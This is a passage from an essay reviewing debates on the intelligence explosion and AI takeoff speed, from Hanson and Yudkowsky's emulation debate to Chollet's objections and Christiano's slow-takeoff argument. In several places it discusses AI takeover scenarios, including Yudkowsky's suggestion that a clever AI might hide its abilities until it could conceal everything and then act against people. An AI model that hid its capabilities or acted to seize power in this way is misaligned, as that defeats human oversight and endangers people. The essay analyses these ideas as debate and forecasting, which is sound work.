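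In Hanson's account of the race to emulate a brain, most projects fail within a decade, and their failures show others what not to try. Eventually one produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, and the news brings enormous investment to its rivals. Hanson could not think of many ways to emulate a brain, so he expected the rivals to copy the successful approach and to be at most about a year behind. The projects then compete to make emulations cheaper. Large savings come easily at first but soon become hard to find. Once an emulation costs less than the wages of some profession, somebody starts selling them, even at the risk of leaking secrets, because the revenue is too large to refuse. Regulators and customers take months or years to adjust. The leader might make many trillions, and its home country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but neither would own it.

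The economy would still change radically. Fast emulations would design better chips and better emulations, and Hanson expected growth to settle at a new, much higher rate, as it had after farming and industry. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years, or growing just under 5 percent a year. Yudkowsky took Hanson's forecast for the next jump to be a doubling every month, which would make the economy grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Many people would call this an explosion too. The two sides disagreed about whether it would begin suddenly in one place and leave everyone else behind.

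Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, argued that it might. A project can copy an emulation as often as its computers allow. Suppose the leader scans a few experts who share its aims. Instead of choosing from thousands of people with the right skills, it now has millions of workers who all want the same thing. It can test copies for loyalty, even if that destroys some of them, and restore saved versions before the workers' values drift. A government could run such a project in secret, and Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave a private firm in charge of one. A million fast copies could also try to write an AI from scratch, in which case the future Hanson expected would lead directly to the one Yudkowsky expected.

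Hanson replied that companies would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He conceded that one could imagine a Stalin running such a project, and proposed that everyone agree to avoid that. He also told Shulman his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants", and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible.

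Shulman had the stronger argument in this exchange. Hanson's case for leaks depends largely on projects wanting to make money, and a government may have other goals. The copies are also an answer to UberTool, because a team that needs a large community to supply its small insights could run that community on its own computers. Neither of them discussed whether millions of copies of a few people would have as many different ideas as millions of strangers.

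Yudkowsky objected instead that emulations were just "people in silicon instead of carbon", so a world full of them would be more of the same, only faster, not Good's explosion. But he doubted that anyone could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without learning enough to make it smarter too. He also found it hard to believe that minds smarter, faster and far more numerous than humans would let humans trade them as property for more than a week.

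### Jane Street and after

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world. This presupposed an explosion, so the debate was only about how much of the new world the first movers would control. Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Both lost votes, but Yudkowsky lost more, and the final count was 32 for Yudkowsky and 33 for Hanson. Hanson called this a win, putting the word in quotation marks, and added that contrarians usually win such debates.

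In Econlib (2013), the economist Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, if one arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible.

By 2019 Hanson was making his case in terms of "lumpiness", or whether progress comes in a few large pieces or many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by a group that studies the future of AI, he explained why this affects how soon people should prepare. If human-level AI is two centuries away on average and depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving is about half a percent every year, including next year, so it makes sense to prepare early. If it depends on thousands of small advances, it will take two centuries, give or take 10 percent, and there is no hurry.

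Hanson pointed to citations as evidence that progress is not very lumpy. In every academic field, the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives have also improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a lump, but thought it was in line with the previous 70 years of computing. Citations are an odd measure of progress here, because they count how often researchers mention an idea, not how much it improves a machine. Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He thought the research on human origins pointed to several modest improvements that together made language and culture possible.

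In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and expects AI to be catastrophic. Hanson now explained growth by how fast people innovate and how fast innovations spread, and thought the second mattered more. He argued that culture must have been essential, because humans had had their brains for perhaps half a million years before growth took off. Shapira later responded that a new idea can get from one part of a large AI to another in under a millisecond, so if slow spreading is what holds growth back, such an AI should grow extremely fast. Hanson had also said that small parts of the world find it hard to grow faster than the whole. Shapira answered that this is true only of parts that need each other. Horses, for example, have not shared in the growth of the human economy, which no longer needs them for transport.

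Hanson's core position has hardly changed since 2008. He told AI Impacts that the chance of foom was not zero but that many people still overestimated it, and in 2024 he still expected growth to jump to a doubling about every two months. But he came to see the issue as less urgent. In 2008 he agreed that machine intelligence was already well worth considering. By 2019 he thought that AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and took up far too large a share of serious thinking about the future. He said that building up a research field to deal with its dangers was like asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

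Recent progress counts against Hanson's long timeline. He had relied on experienced AI researchers, who in his view uniformly said they were not close, and in 2024 he still thought AI might need another hundred years, judging by how slowly machines were taking over human jobs. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by August 2026 AI systems were doing 26 percent of the AI research and development at Anthropic with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. But the two competing companies reported this progress within about a month of each other, which looks more like the race Hanson described than like one project leaving the rest behind.

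## The programmers' case that the idea is confused

Hanson expected machines to transform the economy, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how suddenly this would happen and how widely the gains would spread. Many programmers had a more basic objection. They thought that people who talked about an intelligence explosion were confused about intelligence, or had forgotten how much harder engineering gets as a system grows.

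### Is design exponentially hard?

On 30 October 2010 the Hacker News user billswift posted a link to *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The Singularity Institute was MIRI's old name, and the scary idea was that advanced AI would end the human race. One commenter doubted that a hard takeoff was even possible, because "designing things seems to in general be exponentially hard". Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

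1. The difficulty of designing something grows exponentially with the number of states it can be in, at least if P is not equal to NP (a conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly).
2. A more intelligent AI is a more complicated thing to design.
3. Each version of an AI is only slightly more intelligent than the last, which is too little to make up for the extra difficulty.
4. So the AI's progress levels off or becomes logarithmic, and there is no explosion.

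Someone replied that humans have had the same brains for thousands of years and have still kept growing exponentially, just by improving their knowledge and culture. An AI could do that too, and could also buy or hack computers to get thousands of times more processing power. This is a good answer to step 3, because an AI's resources can then grow much faster than its cleverness.

Another reader pointed out that even a logarithm eventually goes to infinity. That is true, but the growth can be too slow to matter. If progress follows a base-10 logarithm and the first step takes ten days, the tenth step comes after about 27 million years.

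The argument depends mostly on step 3, for which the commenter gave no evidence. Step 1 sounds more like established science because it appeals to a famous conjecture.

### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A list of 300 names is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group. Tens of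 thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern replied to arguments of this kind from the novelist Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft. Naam thought that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows at least as fast as the square of its intelligence. Gwern first filled in the steps they had left out. In the full version of the argument, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes such as NP, and nobody can solve these tasks except at small sizes. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, for slightly larger rewards that make little difference in the long run, so even very intelligent AIs won't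 change much.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks every premise is false or doubtful. The hardness results are about methods that always find the exact best answer, even in the worst case, and people rarely need that. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem, yet researchers have found the exact best route for as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. If a problem is still too hard, an engineer can often change it, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot doesn't need to see as well as a person.

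The theory also ignores constant factors, such as hardware speed and how well the code is written. One agent can be a thousand times faster than another even when both face the same exponential growth in difficulty. A small advantage can decide a contest. Based on its 2016 rating, the chess program Komodo would be expected to score about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

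Myhrvold's own examples weaken his argument, because Go and chess are hard in the complexity theorist's sense and computers already play both better than people. Gwern also quotes Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, who wrote that P ≠ NP "says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". If P ≠ NP limits computers, it plausibly limits brains as well. Robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution to defeat humanity, even if they couldn't solve every NP problem quickly.

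Gwern wins the argument about complexity theory, but this doesn't show that AI is easy to improve. The Hacker News commenter could drop P and NP and argue that, in practice, each improvement to an AI is much harder to find than the last, which is a claim about AI research that no theorem settles.

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which provided an unusual test of how much the theory matters here. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, another standard hard problem, which can be described with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 4 on, switch 9 off or switch 12 on", and at least one of the three must be in the right position. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. The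 hypothesis says that any method that always answers this question takes exponential time, meaning that for *n* switches it needs at least 2^*cn* steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

So a problem that programmers used as a model of hardness turns out not to be exponentially hard, strictly speaking, but the new methods are only just faster than exponential. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and the posts below it, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). For a million switches, the number of steps would have about 117,000 digits, compared with about 301,000 for trying every setting. The formula also leaves out constants, which can be enormous. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every setting only when there are more than 10^10,000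 switches, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

Gwern notes that by 2012 ordinary programs had solved planning problems with more than a million variables and 100 million rules, because these problems were not the worst cases. Nearly everyone believed the hypothesis at the time, and its refutation has not made the programs any faster.

P versus NP is still open, and Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He also points out that the answer might make little practical difference. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P ≠ NP might be true while neural networks work fine on the problems people care about. Neither conjecture ever had much bearing on an intelligence explosion. The fact that an AI found the refutation matters more than the result itself. Human experts had missed this discovery about algorithms for 27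 years, so it is some evidence that AI can do the kind of research that improves AI.

### A mind with nothing to tweak

On 29 October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb against Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He published the text on his blog, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He thought Bostrom's argument needed six premises: that minds exist, that brains are ordinary matter, that much better minds are possible, that computers can still get much faster, that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and that it would want to improve itself. Cegłowski mostly accepted the first four, and his arguments about self-improvement are mostly against the last two.

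One of Cegłowski's arguments uses an analogy with brain surgery. He argued that a hard takeoff requires some feature of the AI that it can repeatedly optimise to get better at self-improvement. He could not find the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he was the best neurosurgeon ever, because everything in a brain is connected to everything else. Neural networks seemed to him just as tangled. AI's successes had come from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and he saw nothing in those networks to tweak, "short of retraining on even more data".

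Matthew Gray answered him in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He argued that an AI that finds a more efficient way to do the arithmetic in a neural network can patch itself, restart and work faster, without knowing which part of itself is good at what. It could also use its own code to build a "child". Gray is right that an AI doesn't need a separate part for self-improvement in order to improve. His reply on the networks and data was less forceful, mainly that Cegłowski might be correct but that it was worth preparing anyway. A commenter in the 2008 debate had already seen the better reply, that an AI that can't usefully edit its own network can still build a better successor. In this case, it would do so by planning and running the retraining.

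Cegłowski next questioned the assumption that an intelligent machine would be ambitious. The smartest person he had ever met, an old roommate, lay around playing World of Warcraft. Gray replied that companies profit from AI that solves more problems and have no similar reason to build a lazy one. The self-improvement loop can also run without the AI caring about getting smarter, if a company tells it to work on the next model.

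On speed, Cegłowski argued that even the smartest people start out helpless and need years of contact with the world, and that the first AI would develop on a human timescale because it would have only humans to learn from. Gray replied that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, has seen 100,000 after 20 years. Britain's National Health Service sees about that many people in 3.6 hours, so an AI trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of some 50,000 years of experience. Gray's argument is convincing for skills that people have already recorded, but less so for new science, where the AI would have to wait for the results of new experiments.

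The cats and emus in the talk are about something else. Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and in the 1930s the Australian army failed to wipe out the emus. These examples bear on whether a superintelligence could get its way with people, but not on whether one would arise. (Gray's answer was that a machine can hire people over the internet, which doesn't work on cats.)

Cegłowski then turned from intelligence to the people who worry about it. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say a UFO is coming and whose argument nobody can fault. He thought you should still send them away, because everything else about them looks like a cult. He called this the outside view, though he was judging the sort of people who made the prediction rather than the record of similar cases. He compared belief in superintelligence to a religion, and complained that it made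 rich men in the technology industry grandiose and distracted people from surveillance and other harms AI was already causing.

Some of these complaints may be right even if an intelligence explosion is possible, since a true belief can still make people behave badly. But they can't show that it is impossible. Gray pointed out that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, and that anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Cegłowski defended relying on appearances because very clever people can argue you into almost anything, which is a reason to be cautious about long arguments, including the ones in his talk.

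### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

François Chollet's *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) was harder for believers to wave away, because Chollet, then at Google, had written Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks. Yudkowsky went through it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's case has four main premises:

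1. Intelligence is always tied to a body, an environment and a set of problems, so there is no general intelligence to increase.
2. A better brain therefore gives its owner little extra power, as the lives of very clever people show.
3. Civilisation, not any single brain, does the improving, and it has been improving itself for a long time.
4. Self-improving systems run into bottlenecks, and in practice their progress is linear or flattens out.

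For the first premise, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is more flexible. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next flip a chance of heads of

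(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 probability of heads on the next flip. With enough flips it accurately estimates the bias of any coin, but it can't detect the pattern in heads, tails, heads, tails, as a person can. So some methods are more general than others, provided the world contains patterns. If every sequence of flips were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would tell you nothing about the next flip, and no method would help. The theorem averages over worlds like that, and ours is not one of them.

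Yudkowsky won this exchange. Aaronson, whom he quotes, more bluntly called it "not a promising sign" to use the theorem to say anything useful about the limits of AI. Readers of the LessWrong thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* made the same objection, although the person who posted the essay was grateful to have learned about the theorem.

Chollet also made a version of the argument that does not depend on the theorem. He suggested that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it comes with fixed ideas about having hands, eyes and a mouth. Yudkowsky thought that people could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to fly planes. His more important point was that a mind may need some experience of each new setting, but not much. He asked why it would matter if an AI took three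 days to learn to use an octopus body.

In support of the second premise, Chollet wrote that if brainpower were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world. Aaronson commented, "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" These are good examples of people solving such problems, but none of the three took over the world. Yudkowsky's better answer was that all human brains have nearly the same design and size, so differences between people are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would be wrong to infer that no human can reach the Moon. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and played far better than any human. No person, however gifted, could have worked out the game alone and then beaten the masters.

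Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who replied on the blog Windows on Theory, took a position between them. He agreed with Chollet that people who change history usually need more than intelligence, and thought it unhelpful to treat computers as a new species. But he also thought a simulated population of average humans would speed up science if it were larger and faster than the real one. So an AI that can do research could speed up science without being a genius or having "general intelligence" in any deep sense, if a company can run a million copies of it.

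The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made another argument against the second premise in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, a *New Yorker* essay of March 2021. He argued that if intelligence could raise intelligence, raising it should be easiest at the low end. Yet plenty of people have an IQ of 130, some have 160, and none of them can raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100 or even make an animal smarter. Programmers on Hacker News had also complained about treating intelligence as a score that you can tweak upwards.

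Chiang's test is fair, but he wrongly applied it to brains, which people can't rewrite. They can rewrite programs, and engineers of ordinary intelligence have been improving weak AI systems for decades. Gray had already made this distinction in 2017, when he wrote that effort spent on improving the thinker achieves much more for computers than for people. Chiang was more convincing when he compared Good's argument to Anselm's attempt to prove that God exists from the definition of God, because defining an ultraintelligent machine does not show that anyone can build one. He added that none of this proves an explosion impossible.

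Chollet later treated intelligence as something he could test. In 2019 he released ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to measure how well a system copes with tasks it has not seen. In a 2025 remark that Willison (2025) quotes, he described the first version as the simplest test he could make of "fluid intelligence" and said that a system that failed it had almost no ability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. This view is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of his first premise. If machines can have more or less of this ability, there is something for them to increase, even if it is not general in the theorem's sense.

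### Who does the improving?

On the third premise, Chollet thought that intelligence had never been much of a bottleneck in designing AI. No single person could do it, and a civilisation of billions, with its books, computers and mathematics, was doing it over a very long time. He concluded that one superhuman AI could not build something smarter than itself, any more than one human could. Cegłowski had made the same point with the castaways of *Gilligan's Island*, a television comedy, who couldn't build a boat even though one of them was a brilliant professor. He said that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making chips again.

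Gray replied that a server farm would hold whole villages of Einsteins, each of whom could pass a new skill to all the others at once. But Intel's designers on the island lack factories, suppliers and machine tools, which more Einsteins would not supply quickly. An AI at a frontier lab, however, starts with the company's chips and everything people have published. The island example shows that nobody can make hardware without an economy, but it doesn't settle how far an AI could get by improving software on the hardware it has.

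Yudkowsky offered two examples from games as evidence that one mind can beat a civilisation. Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything humans had learned about Go. Yudkowsky asked why building AI should be different.

One possible answer is that a game of Go needs nothing from outside the computer. A program can play itself millions of times, and the winner of each game is clear at once, but testing a new way of training a large model requires training one. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he estimated the effect of faster researchers. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had only ordinary access to computers. He expected at most a fivefold speed-up if computers were 1,000 times faster and the researchers were ordinary.

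Judging by those guesses, the two mainly disagreed about how much speeding up the researchers would change. Chollet thought it would change little, and Yudkowsky thought it would change a lot, though far less than proportionally. They wrote less about this question, the compute bottleneck, than about octopuses, and in 2017 neither had measurements to settle it.

Chiang agreed with Chollet about who does the improving. He expected innovation to keep accelerating, but preferred to call this a technological explosion because it comes from billions of people using better tools. He wrote that giving one clever person better software helps a little, but the benefits are much greater when everyone has it. He assumed that people would have to remain part of the process, which believers in an intelligence explosion dispute.

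### Does progress run in a straight line?

As part of his last premise, Chollet wrote that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, meaning by a constant factor at each step. This is false. Yudkowsky cited world GDP as a counterexample, and a reader of the LessWrong thread mentioned populations and nuclear chain reactions.

Chollet's case was stronger on science. He argued that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was not moving much faster than in 1920. Barak disagreed, and said that science speeds up because scientists use its results, such as computer simulations, to get further results. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent history, but he blamed bureaucracy and the need to educate every new human from scratch, and didn't expect a single AI to have either problem.

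They were partly measuring different things, since GDP can grow exponentially while the number of great discoveries per decade stays the same. Chollet took this up again on Lex Fridman's podcast, in a clip called *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He said the soaring number of published papers shows how many resources science consumes, not how much progress it makes. He also said that when one part of a self-improving system gets better, another part becomes the bottleneck. If he was right, science had needed more and more people to keep a steady pace. That is a reason to doubt an explosion, but it leaves open what would happen if the number of researchers could double every few months.

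Chollet and Yudkowsky also meant different things by "self-improving". Chollet said that people are already surrounded by self-improving systems, since robots help make better robots and money makes more money, and none of these systems has exploded. Yudkowsky replied that this stretches the term to cover any positive feedback loop, including a nuclear bomb, and that what matters is how fast a loop runs. Both points are correct. Chollet had shown that a loop isn't enough for an explosion, as Hanson had when he asked what "recursive" meant, but not that every loop is slow.

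In the LessWrong thread, a reader who rejected nearly everything else in the essay accepted its argument about bottlenecks as valid, and added that it was basically Hanson's and several years old. Yudkowsky answered that intelligent agents work around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing and did not run out of wheat in 1200. But the speed of a takeoff depends on how long it takes to work around them.

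The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has since put forward a version of the argument that drops the claims about general intelligence and, unlike Chollet's in 2017, doesn't depend on denying that AI can do AI research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that models will become central to building their successors and expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. But he also expects friction to grow as a lab puts more agents and computing power on a problem, because the agents will repeat each other more and more of their work will go to waste. He therefore thinks progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

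## The case for a fast takeoff without a sudden jump

Lambert expects friction to keep progress close to a straight line, while Yudkowsky expected an explosion within weeks or hours. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, took a position between them. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicted that AI would make the world economy grow explosively, but only after several years of merely very fast growth. The essay revived some of Hanson's gradualism without the brain emulations. Christiano thought people in AI safety roughly agreed that progress would already be extremely fast by the time AI reached the human level, but disagreed about the years before that.

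Paul Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", meaning that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

### How fast "slow" is

An economy that doubles in *T* years at a steady rate grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 each year. Alexander put the world economy's current doubling time at about 25 years.

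| Time to double | Growth per year | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% | 1.3 times as large |
| 8 years | 9.1% | 2.4 times |
| 4 years | 18.9% | 5.7 times |
| 2 years | 41.4% | 32 times |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times |

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky used China's economic growth of 8 percent a year as an example of a country catching up quickly. For a slow takeoff, the whole world's economy would have to grow more than twice that fast for four years.

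Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff means more change, sooner. If superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, the world looks fairly normal until shortly before then in a fast takeoff, whereas in a slow one weaker AI has already transformed it. Weaker AI would also speed up AI research, so superintelligence might arrive earlier too, as the LessWrong post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out. Yudkowsky called Christiano's framing disingenuous, because the date isn't fixed and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later than he did. Both descriptions are accurate, but Christiano was measuring time relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky was measuring it from today.

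The term "slow takeoff" confused people for years. Another LessWrong post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argued for "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because newcomers kept taking "slow" to mean that AI was a long way off.

The test has its own problem, because it measures speed as well as smoothness. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually but remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output much until just before it takes over. A reply to that post gives the example of AI that can replace people completely and whose output triples every year. Say people produce 81 units a year and AI produces 1 in the first year. Total output in successive years is then 82, 84, 90, 108, 162 and 324. The first one-year doubling is the last step, and in the four years before it the economy almost doubled, from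 82 to 162. With a little growth in what people produce, it would pass Christiano's test. If AI output instead quadruples every year, growth is just as smooth, but the economy grows by only about 50 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. He argues that the slightly worse AI will already be nearly as useful, so it will bring almost as much growth and military power.

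The argument is that investors would prevent a sudden jump. If a company can spend some amount on an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it could probably have spent half as much on one that would merely transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits, so somebody would have done it. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. An AI that speeds up research a little will come before one that speeds it up a lot, which will come before one that speeds it up enormously.

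*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares three older technologies. Early guns were worse than crossbows in some ways and better in others, and they improved through many separate inventions. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because very few people were working on it and partly because there are few intermediate stages between a glider and an aeroplane. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly despite an enormous effort, because a chain reaction does not happen at all until several breakthroughs have been made. Christiano accepted nuclear weapons as probably the best counterexample to his view. He expected AI to be more like guns, since it has many parts and many people would be trying to make money from it.

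Yudkowsky's main evidence in 2008 was human evolution, but Christiano argued that it doesn't carry over well to AI. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, he replied, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that had never mattered before. AI companies do care about those abilities and would not leave an easy improvement unmade. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions overnight. Its sales can jump like that only because it had neglected something obvious.

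This reply weakens the analogy but doesn't make it evidence for a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that evolution still showed that a fairly small change to a brain can bring a wide range of new abilities at once, whatever it was selecting for.

### Looking for jumps in the past

The day before Christiano's essay appeared, AI Impacts published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a survey of reasons to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The survey measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Chess programs made a jump of just over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seemed rare. AI Impacts had confirmed about five in all of technology, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. Of those it listed, only nuclear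 weapons seemed very important.

AI Impacts then went through eleven arguments that AI would be an exception and found none convincing, though it called the question open. One argument was that a developer can copy the first AGI onto huge numbers of computers at once. AI Impacts replied that a new audio player can be copied the same way without dramatic effect, because the computers were already running a slightly worse one.

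Another argument was that steady technical progress could suddenly become much more valuable when it crossed a threshold. AI Impacts imagined guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets go faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. They would get there early and at great expense, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. This argument resembles Christiano's point about investors, and both assume that investors can see the threshold coming.

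On the intelligence explosion itself, AI Impacts noted that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world. It conceded, however, that an explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. The rarity of jumps is therefore good evidence against one project leaping ahead, but much weaker evidence against a chain of small improvements that keeps accelerating. AI Impacts also had not checked whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for several board games, was a jump, although people had offered it as an example.

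Daniel Kokotajlo, also writing for AI Impacts, looked for precedents in economic history. One case was the 300 years after 1300, when world output doubled even though it had not doubled in the previous 1,200 years. This did not technically count as skipping the slower doubling, because output had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output then declined, so some of the growth after 1300 may have been recovery.

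Grace (2018) complained in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, the introduction to the AI Impacts collection, that years of debate had changed few minds. Fourteen months later, a LessWrong user asked where the rebuttals to the two pieces were, and said that the lack of a response made a fast takeoff look less likely. MIRI's staff replied that they still disagreed but had not had time to write a proper answer. One of them offered a caricature, which they admitted was unfair, of two people arguing about a future bomb without knowing any nuclear physics. One pictures better TNT and the other a small Sun. Nate Soares of MIRI expected some team to switch on a new kind of system that learned much faster than the old kind, even if the new system's own progress was smooth. He thought "discontinuity" was the wrong word for this view.

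### Ninety-five percent of the ideas

Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff speeds* section by section in September 2021, in an online chat that MIRI later published. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) then argued directly for about two hours.

Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions of a technology come first but denied that they are nearly as useful. An hour before Fermi's reactor worked, a pile of uranium in Chicago was almost critical but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80 percent slower. He knew of no cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He concluded that people could always find precursors after a sudden takeoff, but that these would not have given much warning.

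Christiano answered that DeepMind's jump in Go came from a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led, and that such jumps become hard once an industry has invested trillions. Yudkowsky replied that investment rarely covers every path, and that the invention that matters may be a strange prototype outside an industry's main line of development, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was in transport. He also asked how Nvidia could charge about ten times what its AI chips cost to make if competition closes gaps so well. Christiano expected rivals to reduce that margin. Nvidia instead became one of the most valuable companies in the world over the following years, which slightly supports Yudkowsky, though a lasting lead in chips is much smaller than a lead that lets one project take over everything.

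Yudkowsky also thought output was the wrong thing to measure. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but regulators took far longer to approve it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly affect the economy. He expected growth to stay around 5 percent a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore regulators killed everyone. A clever AI might also hide its abilities, and if it could conceal only 95 percent of what it was doing, it would wait until it could conceal everything before acting. Christiano found it improbable that every country would refuse to build new factories, solar panels and robots.

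Yudkowsky again compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in *k* has an enormous effect. He said an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or an hour, before one that was great at it. Christiano thought people and AI would speed up research together, perhaps doubling the field's pace in a year, then in six months, then in three. He argued that AI would overtake human researchers as soon as it was roughly as fast as they were, and asked why that should happen only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew how to measure the speed of AI progress.

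Christiano's view has held up better on this point so far. When he proposed that AI would gradually automate AI research, Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of it sounded like something from after the end of the world. GovAI's figures for Anthropic show that a partly automated stage exists, but also that AI's share of the work can rise from almost nothing to a quarter in five months. That is more gradual than a jump in a single afternoon, but it leaves governments little time to react.

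### Trend lines and hidden thresholds

Readers soon had a real example to argue about in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky regarded it as a surprising leap. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the debate, pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts the next word.

Gwern replied that trends do not continue by themselves. Each one consists of a series of methods that improve quickly and then level off, and it stops if nobody finds the next method. He also said that the score did not show what a model could do, and that nobody could have known in advance from the numbers that a score of 0.90 would be largely useless and 0.80 useful. Alexander illustrated this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to about 200, society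 changes completely.

Yudkowsky called the appeal to smooth trends a shell game because he thought the smooth quantities were not the ones people cared about. Christiano said this was "totally bogus". He was happy to predict gradual progress in revenue, in jobs done by AI or on any existing benchmark, and he said Yudkowsky should name a better measure if he thought those were the wrong ones.

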